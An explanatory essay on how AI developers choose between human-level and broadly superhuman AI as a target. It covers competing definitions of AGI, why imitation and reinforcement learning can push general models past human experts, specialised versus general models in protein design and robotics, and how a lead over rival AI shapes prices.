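# Human-level or broadly superhuman: how AI developers choose a capability target

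## What "human-level" and "broadly superhuman" mean

Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems, each of which can write, program, analyse data and operate other software. When they describe where this work should lead, they mix two different targets. Human-level AI matches human experts across most cognitive work, at a stated cost and speed. Broadly superhuman AI clearly outperforms the best human experts across most cognitive work. Developers mostly use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), which tends to mean the first target, and superintelligence, which tends to mean the second, though neither term has a fixed meaning.

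Both targets cover many fields, unlike specialised superhuman AI, which is built for one field and far exceeds human experts there. The usual example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence.

A developer that wants AI to be a competent substitute for an accountant may begin in much the same way as one that wants AI to outthink every accountant alive, but the two face different costs, customers and risks. Working out which target a company has chosen requires some care with the terms "human-level" and "broadly superhuman".

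### Which humans, which tasks, at what cost

"Human-level" is incomplete until someone specifies which humans, which tasks, and at what cost and speed. Suppose an AI system that reviews commercial contracts is tested on 100 contracts, each with one harmful clause hidden in it. The system finds 80 of them, while a typical lawyer in the field finds 70, an experienced specialist 85, and the best reviewer anyone can hire 95. The system is above human level if the standard is the typical lawyer, but below it if the standard is the specialist.

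Lawyers who find a bad clause also have to negotiate it out. If the system manages that in 30 cases out of 100 and the typical lawyer manages 60, the system now falls short of the typical lawyer too on the whole job. The comparison also depends on cost and speed. The system finds its 80 clauses by reading each contract several hundred times and comparing its own answers, which takes ten minutes and $900 of computing. The typical lawyer takes three hours and charges $600, so the system is superhuman in speed but more expensive. On a budget of $600, the same system finds only 65 clauses, which puts it below the typical lawyer even at finding bad clauses.

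Whether a test score counts as human-level also depends on which people the model is compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported a score in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?* summarises a later analysis that put the model at the 69th percentile of all test takers and the 48th of those who passed, which made it about average among people who could go on to practise law.

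Published definitions differ on which humans a system should be compared with, sometimes within one company. At Google DeepMind, *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English essays are compared with those of fluent, literate adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The papers share three authors. The change makes some sense because the 2026 framework measures broad faculties, such as memory and attention, rather than skill in particular trades. But a system that reasons better than half of all high-school graduates may still be of no use to a law firm.

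If human-level AI matches experts across most cognitive work, it already exceeds any one person in breadth, since nobody is an expert surgeon, tax lawyer and chip designer at once. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that only large groups of top experts have expert ability in every field. Broadly superhuman AI would differ from human-level AI by doing each thing better than the people who do it best.

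OpenAI's charter defines the relevant tasks as "economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The threshold could therefore move without any change in the system. Morris and colleagues count cognitive tasks but not physical ones, and they do not list the tasks or specify what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

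Most definitions don't specify cost or speed. Burnell and colleagues want speed measured alongside ability, since a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is worth more than one that needs six hours. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives a rare complete definition. Its "top-human-expert-dominating AI" has to equal or beat the leading specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The group imagines that the system exists today, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of American remote-work jobs, and to do any tenth of those jobs at once using no more than half of the country's AI computing capacity. Nobody can run this test, but it does rule out a system that matches experts only at absurd expense.

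### A scale of levels

Morris and colleagues proposed the field's most familiar scale. It rates AI systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with skilled people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. The examples below are theirs, and the column for general systems records their judgement in September 2023. The table omits Level 0, which covers calculators and other tools without AI.

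| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
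| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* tasks. A "Competent AGI" (level 2) must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and may be Superhuman on some of them. The rule matters because abilities develop unevenly. A model could outperform every mathematician and still be at level 2 because it reaches only that level on most other tasks.

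On this scale, human-level AI falls at about level 3 and broadly superhuman AI at level 5. Definitions of "AGI" vary. Morris and colleagues judged that many existing ones fit level 2, while the one in OpenAI's charter fits level 4.

Percentiles run out at the top. A system that narrowly beats the world's best specialist and one that leaves that specialist hopelessly behind both outperform 100% of humans. The AI Futures Project handles this by measuring in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. It imagines drawing people without limit from the process that produced the human range, finds the percentile at which an AI would fall, and converts that percentile into standard deviations from the median, *s*. Superintelligence then requires

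s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median professional)]

at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the best human stands 4 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to stand at 12. The factor of two is a convention, and no real people live out there to check the measurement against. Still, it states how far above the best human "clearly" is, which few definitions do.

According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five grades of generality based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. The criticism seems right, because much commercial AI falls somewhere between mastering one task and mastering nearly all of them.

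By 2026, people still used these terms differently despite the scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told *Scientific American*'s Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AGI to mean roughly median human intelligence and requires superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts, a higher bar than outperforming each expert individually. The definitions listed by the evaluation organisation METR include one based on generating $100 billion in profit rather than on any measure of ability.

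The confusion became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that an eight-year-old could surely do some trivial things that Astra could not. Both may be right, because Brockman meant a model that works through professional software, often at superhuman speed, while Walsh meant one with every human cognitive ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed, but added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

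### Compute, frontier models and open weights

A model uses computation at two points. The developer uses training compute once, to create the model. During training, chips adjust the model's parameters, a very large set of internal numbers also known as weights, until its outputs improve. OpenAI told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do this work.

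Inference compute is the compute a model uses each time somebody uses it. The total grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each request. The invented contract reviewer used extra inference compute to improve its accuracy by reading every document several hundred times. Even one person's use can be expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

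A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is far from one now. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* warns that people often use "frontier AI" and "foundation model" interchangeably. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall the downloaded copies. Users can reach a closed model only through services its developer controls, so the developer can change the price, add safeguards or withdraw the model.

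### What developers say they aim for

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only matches humans at this work does not meet the definition, nor does one that needs constant supervision. Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defines AGI more loosely as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

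Three months later, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever added a higher target in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The two targets are hard to distinguish, because a system above expert level in most domains would also meet the charter's definition of AGI. The difference lies mainly in the word "dramatically", which the post did not quantify.

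In 2025 "superintelligence" became the more prominent term. Altman wrote in a post quoted by TIME that OpenAI was turning its aim beyond AGI to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". A month earlier he had said that a "long continuation" would lead from AGI to superintelligence. On 30 July Mark Zuckerberg published Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he declared superintelligence "in sight" and promised it to everyone, but did not define it. His examples were helping people reach their goals, create things and be better friends, none of which obviously requires a machine that beats the best human experts. Microsoft adopted the term later that year as "humanist superintelligence".

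In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also promised an AI "research intern" by September 2026, and Altman spoke of building a "personal AGI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. The company still used the term superintelligence in an April 2026 policy paper, quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), and defined it as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, left out the last clause and wrote only of outperforming the smartest humans. The clause matters because, if people may use AI, each better model raises the standard that the next one has to beat.

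By June 2026 OpenAI's stated goals were an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. Altman and Pachocki (2026) also wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They now expected AI systems to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its own researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* read this as a retreat from the previous autumn's goal of a fully autonomous researcher. Altman and Pachocki also called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when needed.

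The researcher and the personal AGI differ most in cost. A laboratory can afford to spend thousands of dollars a day on a machine that speeds up its research. An assistant for eight billion people has to be cheap to run, and it could be very useful while knowing less than the best specialists. Yet OpenAI released a single general model, Astra, rather than a separate system for each purpose. When the company presented Astra, it showed the model formatting a contract and booking a tennis court, and reported that it had helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers. Every developer in this history that defines its target sets a minimum, but none gives a level at which it would consider the system good enough and stop.

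The research intern is the only goal specific enough to compare with existing systems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met this goal, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's figures for the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

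## Why general training does not stop at human level

Neither the developers' stated goals nor the training process sets an upper limit on a general model's capability. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of text, most of it written by people, and then reward it for good results on practice tasks. Predicting text pulls the model towards human performance, though it can end up somewhat higher. Rewards pull it towards whatever scores well, with no cutoff at the score a human expert would get.

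### Learning from people

In the first stage, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the word that did come next. A model that predicted perfectly would continue an essay as its author might have, mistakes included, and would continue a beginners' chess game with beginners' moves.

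Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to show that a model trained to imitate people can outdo the best person it learned from. They trained several small models, each with 50 million parameters, on about a billion games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next move from a game's written moves, without ever seeing a board or the rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, forfeiting any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

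The models that learned from players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

A model can outperform the players it copies by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose 100 weak players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other sixty split evenly among twenty different blunders. A model that copies the players faithfully will play the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays the move it considers most likely, it will play the best move every time, because forty players chose that move and only three chose each blunder.

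The setting that controls this choice is called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as its learned probabilities suggest, while near 0 it almost always picks the likeliest. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of their set-up, an imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat its best teacher. If *k* players contribute equally, a perfect imitator plays a mixture of their strategies, and its expected score R is the average of theirs:

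R(imitator) = (1/k) × [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)] ≤ R(best player)

The ratings of about 1500 appeared at a temperature of 0.001. At that temperature, the chance of winning for the model trained on the weakest players was on average about two percentage points higher per position than at temperature 1, and more than five points higher in some positions. One would expect this pattern if most of the benefit comes from avoiding a few serious blunders.

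Averaging helps only when people make different mistakes. If most of the 100 players share a misconception, the most likely move will reflect it. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the stronger groups, and think this explains why the third model did not outperform its players. They also say that their result concerns removing errors and is not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not.

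Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two more ways a model can outperform those it imitates. They built a fictional world of people, places and facts, had simulated experts write about it, and trained the old language model GPT-2 on that writing. In the averaging test, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, yet the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

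A model can also learn each subject from the people who know it. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so a model that predicts legal text well has mostly learned from lawyers. When the simulated experts kept mostly to their own subjects, the model could become highly accurate even though each expert knew only a small fraction of all the material. A model can also combine what different people know. If one expert knows which town a novelist was born in and another knows which country the town is in, the model may be able to name the novelist's country, although neither expert could.

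These results explain how one model can discuss tax, surgery and Dostoevsky. They are weaker evidence that imitation alone would make it far better at tax than the best tax lawyer. The chess models ended up weaker than many club players, and someone in the fictional world already knew the correct answers.

### Learning from results

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. The check can be a program that runs the model's code, a list of correct answers, or the rules of a game.

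The best-known early demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. It started with the rules of Go and random moves, played against itself, and learned only from who won. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts, and that network played worse than AlphaGo Zero even though it was better at predicting the experts' moves.

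Self-play training does not change when the system reaches the level of a human champion. The reward for winning stays the same, and the system always faces an evenly matched opponent because it plays against a copy of itself that improves at the same rate. Progress slows when the system runs out of compute, when the learning method stops working, or when the task has little headroom, meaning that the best experts already play nearly as well as possible.

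Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI in general will now have to learn from its own attempts. David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. Even unlimited human data would leave out theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered. A system that learns from its own attempts produces new data and makes harder attempts as it improves.

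Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language a computer can check. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with the checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that applied the same idea to an ordinary language model in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded its R1-Zero model for correct final answers and gave it no worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a difficult American competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 71%.

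Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest where a machine can measure the result. For a business plan, a developer usually has to ask people which of two versions looks better. The model then learns to write plans that raters like, and it gets no reward for a strategy they don't recognise as good, even if it would have worked well. Silver and Sutton say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. That seems too strong, since people can often recognise a good proof or joke that they could not have produced. But human ability still affects training by limiting what raters can judge.

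Their remedy is to measure consequences. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, a language tutor from exam results, and a materials-design system from the tensile strength of the materials it designs. This should eventually work for many tasks, but some will take much longer than others, because a proof checker returns a result in seconds and a resting heart rate may take months to change. A single model that learns from both will probably become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at fitness coaching.

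### Strong skills and weak skills

A general model therefore doesn't reach human level in every skill at the same time. Suppose an accounting firm wants an AI system that can do an accountant's whole job, and that the job consists of five skills. In the table, a human expert scores 100. The scores are invented, and for simplicity, each new generation of the model is assumed to add the same number of points.

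| Skill | Score today | Gain per generation | Score after four generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 140 | 30 | 260 |
| Programming | 120 | 25 | 220 |
| Tax law | 110 | 15 | 170 |
| Advising clients | 70 | 10 | 110 |
| Running a long audit | 40 | 15 | 100 |

The system's average score today is 96, which makes it look nearly human-level. It also beats the expert at three of the five skills, so it already counts as human-level under the rule that Morris and colleagues use, which assigns a system the level it reaches on most tasks. But the firm can't hand over the job, because the system would lose track of an audit in the second week. By the time its audit score reaches 100, the system will be far better than any human expert at data analysis and programming. Waiting for the weakest skill to reach human level therefore produces a system that is superhuman at most of the others.

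The size of the overshoot depends on how closely the skills are linked. If the developer could train auditing alone, data analysis would stay at 140. But an audit involves a lot of data analysis and some programming, so practising audits would probably improve both. The overshoot also shrinks if the firm keeps people for the parts the system does badly. It could buy today's system for the analysis and leave the client meetings and the overall management of the audit to its staff.

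Robot control shows how widely one model's skills can vary. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each language model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then had to perform the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

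OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, against 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. By the time a model can do laundry as well as a person, it will probably play the piano very well.

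### Could a developer stop on purpose?

In a narrow task, a developer can aim for human level and roughly reach it. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their ratings using Maia, a family of chess programs that imitate people in particular rating bands, such as 1100 to 1200. Maia makes the sort of mistakes that people make, so it is useful as a realistic practice partner but not for finding the best move.

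For a general model, the simplest method is to stop training early. In the accounting example, a developer that refused to exceed human experts at anything would have had to stop when data analysis reached 100. If the scores had been rising at the same rates, that happened a little over one generation ago, when programming was at about 87, tax law at 90, advising clients at 57 and running an audit at 20. The developer would have a harmless system that few firms would trust with an audit. A less strict developer could stop general training today and work only on the two weak skills. It would lose less usefulness, and it would limit the overshoot but not prevent it.

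Developers could also withhold data, such as the work of the best experts, but the chess experiment suggests that this is an unreliable way to set a capability level. Zhang and colleagues removed every game by players rated above 1000, and the model still reached about 1500. When they set the cut-off at 1500, the model stayed at that level. The right cut-off depends on how varied people's mistakes are, and a developer would have to work that out for every skill. Reinforcement learning weakens the limit further. AlphaProof, for example, generated a thousand proofs of its own for every human proof it started with.

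Leaving out a whole subject should be more effective. A model trained without any virology will be poor at it, at least until someone gives it the missing material, such as a textbook. This makes sense when the aim is to prevent misuse, but it leaves the model well below human level in that subject, and researchers developing vaccines lose as much help as anyone planning an attack. Even with the subject removed, a model that can combine facts from different sources, as Abreu and colleagues describe, may be able to piece together dangerous facts from harmless ones that the developer kept.

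The third option is to train the model fully and restrict who can use it. OpenAI did this temporarily in June 2026, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a limited set of trusted organisations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of the model with OpenAI's filters for dangerous biology questions switched off. On three of four knowledge benchmarks, it scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. The model still had the ability, and the filters and restricted release determined who could use it.

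A developer that restricts release loses sales, and everyone else loses the use of the model. The developer can recover part of the loss by selling a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs. But the superhuman system still exists, the developer can still use it for its own research, and thieves can still try to steal it. This approach is therefore closer to choosing broadly superhuman AI and reserving it for internal use than to choosing human-level AI.

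A developer could combine the three. It could stop general training once most skills were good enough, put its remaining effort into the weak ones, remove a few dangerous subjects and withhold any capabilities that were still too strong. The resulting system would be uneven and somewhat above human level in places, but much less so than the system in the last column of the table. Developers overshoot partly because training improves skills unevenly and partly because they continue general training after most skills are good enough.

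### Superhuman in one field

Weak skills are not a problem if a system doesn't need them. AlphaFold can't advise a client or run an audit, but biologists don't need it to. Developers can therefore choose specialised superhuman AI as a third target, in addition to a general system at human level and a general system far above it.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, makes the most ambitious case for it. They begin by denying that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is weak by the standards of ordinary chess software. On their view, evolution made people good at a narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival, and people mistake that set for the full range of possible tasks because they can't perceive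 what they are missing. If so, matching people at everything they do is an odd goal for a machine.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has objected that human brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

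Goldfeder and colleagues base their technical argument on the No Free Lunch theorem, a result from the 1990s that, roughly, no learning method is best for every possible problem. A method does well on one class of problems by making assumptions that fit that class, and these will be wrong for others. They add that a model has finite capacity, so capacity used for folding laundry is unavailable for folding proteins. Training on one task can also damage performance on another when the two require conflicting changes to the same parameters, an effect called negative transfer. They expect a protein-folding specialist to beat any system that has to fold both proteins and clothes.

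The theorem proves less than it seems to, because it covers every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern, whereas the tasks people pay for have much in common. Reading instructions, doing arithmetic and noticing mistakes are useful in both law and biology. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. They also make an exception for general systems that send each request to specialised parts of themselves, as some large language models do. So their argument is compatible with a company selling one general model for everything, provided the model is organised this way.

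Their proposed goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't, rather than a collection of narrow tools. Its measure of success is how fast it learns. Artificial Analysis' robot test, which allows five practice attempts per task, measures something similar, and the models it tested were all general ones.

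Microsoft's strategy includes a related idea, which it calls "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it in November 2025 as AI that solves particular problems, mostly within one domain, and has limits on its autonomy. He contrasted it with an unbounded system that can pursue anything. The idea appeals on safety grounds because a system that excels at medicine but lacks knowledge of computer networks has fewer ways to cause harm outside medicine.

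It is less clear that Microsoft can keep its systems that narrow. Suleyman's examples included medical diagnosis, but also an AI companion for everyone, which would have to talk sensibly about almost anything. Diagnosis requires reading untidy notes, understanding what patients mean and deciding which test is worth the money, and the diagnostic system Microsoft presented in 2025 did this by coordinating general language models. Such a system has a specialised purpose, but its models still have broad knowledge, which matters if safety is supposed to come from what the system can't do.

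General models also have a commercial advantage, because a developer can sell the same training run in many markets. Suppose one general run costs $3 billion and serves 30 markets, while a specialised model costs $200 million for each market. The general run costs $100 million per market, half as much as the specialised model, and the developer can enter a thirty-first market for little more than the cost of finding customers. If a good specialised model costs only $20 million, it has the advantage instead, as long as enough buyers want it. Specialised models should therefore do best where they are cheap to train, or so much better that buyers will pay for the difference.

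### Proteins

In 2026, general models began to compete directly with specialised ones in protein design, the usual example of a field where specialised AI is superhuman. A year earlier, OpenAI had built a specialised model of its own. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes this model, GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function.

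OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports a different approach, in which general GPT-6 models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 had to design very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on one of five human proteins. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the laboratory tested 322 designs and found signs of binding in 35. Each target had at least one success, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for just one.

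The general model generated the three-dimensional shapes, and a specialised model called SolubleMPNN then produced an amino acid sequence for each one. Two other specialised models filtered the candidates for testing. The experiment shows that a general model can take over a central step of the work, but not that a laboratory could do without its specialised software.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) cites RFdiffusion, a widely used specialised model for designing protein shapes, as a comparison. RFdiffusion's original paper reported a laboratory success rate of 19%. The table lists this rate alongside other results that 凤凰网 and Faisal report.

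| Test | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small binding proteins that worked in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designs that correctly include a required structural feature, judged by computer | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a protein's whole shape from its sequence (1.0 is perfect) | 0.38 (best unreleased model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

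The laboratory success rates come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. On the second test, GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI also warns that its models may have memorised some answers, because the protein structures in several tests were public.

The last row is the hardest to dismiss. OpenAI's best general model is still very bad at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, the task that made AlphaFold famous. On the task in the row above, a general model appears to have surpassed a specialist by a wide margin. Goldfeder and colleagues were right about folding proteins, at least for now, but the argument from limited capacity doesn't explain why the same general models do so well at related tasks.

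### Robots

*Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, describes how GPT-6 Astra, after its release in September, began both to plan a robot's actions and to control its movements. Robot control had looked like another field that would need its own models. Until recently, a language model connected to a robot mainly planned. It turned a request such as "draw a bridge" into a list of steps, and a separate model, trained on recordings of robots, moved the arm. In one video, Astra drew the Golden Gate Bridge four times with an arm that cost a few hundred dollars, reviewed the camera footage after each attempt, and improved. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said that the model could control one of the company's robots with no extra training, and admitted to not having believed in AI enough.

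The early scores support that reaction. 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it controlled the robot directly and in 74.8% with OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Specialised robot models scored lower than both. Playground, a firm that evaluates robot software, combines several benchmarks into one ranking in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). By late November, language models held the first two places, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

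The same models are slow, expensive and often clumsy. In the tests that 虎嗅网 describes, Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but solved a puzzle with round pieces only twice. It needed 18.56 seconds for one round of reasoning. Putting pens in a pen holder took it four hours and cost $55. On a BMW production line mentioned in the article, a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, enough time for about two rounds of Astra's reasoning.

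Combining a general model with a specialised one can work better than using the specialised one alone. When Astra approved or rejected the movements that a specialised robot model proposed, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without any retraining. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports a success rate of 48% on part of another benchmark when Astra shared control with π0.5, a specialised model. Google DeepMind has combined the two approaches since early 2025, when it replaced its older robot models with the Gemini Robotics series, which builds on its general models. At a major robotics conference in autumn 2026, most participants expected general and specialised models to keep separate roles.

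How long that lasts depends mostly on speed and price. Playground calculates that if progress continues at the rate since September, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each. But three months is a short period to extrapolate from. Even if the forecast is right, a robot that takes minutes per task would be too slow for BMW's line, though it might be useful in home kitchens, where dishwashers differ and speed matters less.

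## What performance above human experts is worth

A general model that exceeds human level has some abilities that its developer could not get by hiring people. How much a buyer will pay for an ability depends on what else could do the job, and people are an alternative only for human-level work.

### The wage as a price ceiling

Suppose a shipping company needs a plan for its ships' routes, speeds and refueling stops. In this invented example, a team of first-rate human planners charges $200,000 a year, and its plans save the company $5 million a year in fuel. A human-level AI system writes equally good plans, but the company won't pay more than $200,000 a year for them, because it can hire the planners for that.

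More generally, the most a buyer will pay is

highest price = price of the next-best option + (value of this work − value of the next-best option's work)

When human-level AI competes with a person, the part in brackets is zero, so the person's fee caps the price. If a superhuman system saves $8 million by finding routes that no planner would have thought of, the company would pay more than that fee, up to $3.2 million, rather than go back to the planners.

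The seller also pays a running cost to have the system do the job, including failed attempts and human checking. Suppose this is $10,000 a year for the human-level system and $50,000 for the superhuman one. If several sellers have equally good systems, they can undercut each other to win customers until the price is close to the running cost.

| Product | Buyer's next-best option | Highest price per year |
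|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, one seller | Human planners at $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Human-level AI, several sellers | The same quality of AI at $10,000 | About $10,000 |
| Superhuman AI, one seller | Human-level AI at $10,000 | $3.01 million |
| Superhuman AI, one seller slightly ahead | AI that saves $7.5 million, at $50,000 | $550,000 |
| Superhuman AI, several equal sellers | The same quality of AI at $50,000 | About $50,000 |

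The planners' fee limits the price only while a single seller has a human-level system. Once others have one too, the price falls by 95%. The superhuman system sells for far more while it competes only with human-level AI, but a rival that is nearly as good cuts that price by over four-fifths. A developer therefore earns money from its lead over the next-best AI, however far both are ahead of people. How long that lead lasts depends on the rivalry between developers.

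The shipping company benefits either way, and when several sellers offer superhuman planning, it pays $50,000 and saves $8 million. Performance above human experts can therefore be worth a great deal to the world while earning fairly little for the firm that sells it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that once people automate a task, its cost and value tend to drop steeply compared with human labour. Workers then move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so which work is economically valuable keeps changing. If a developer aims to match people at today's valuable work, much of that work may have become cheap by the time it succeeds.

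The wage ceiling also changes with supply and demand. The number of good planners is limited, so if a thousand companies wanted a planning team tomorrow, planners' fees would rise, and a sole seller of human-level AI could charge more too. Cheap AI planning would push the fees back down.

### Better work, or the same work faster

A human-level AI system may be worth more than an expert because it can do the same work faster, more cheaply, and with fewer careless mistakes. Only higher-quality work, such as finding routes that no human planner would have found, requires performance above expert level.

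Speed can raise the price of an AI system's work above the wages of human experts who do the same job. If a storm closes a port, a shipping company wants a new plan for its whole fleet within ten minutes, and no human team can write one that quickly. The plan could be worth a lot even if it is no better than the one the company's planners would have produced later.

Low cost mostly brings in new customers. A firm with three ships would never spend $200,000 on planning, but it might spend $10,000. There may be many more small firms than large ones, so a human-level system could do a lot of work that nobody ever paid a person to do.

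Low cost can also buy accuracy. Imagine that the system has to judge whether a route is safe, and is wrong 10% of the time. The company can run it three times and go with the majority. If the mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Still, a company can get some of the reliability it wants from a human-level system by paying for more computation.

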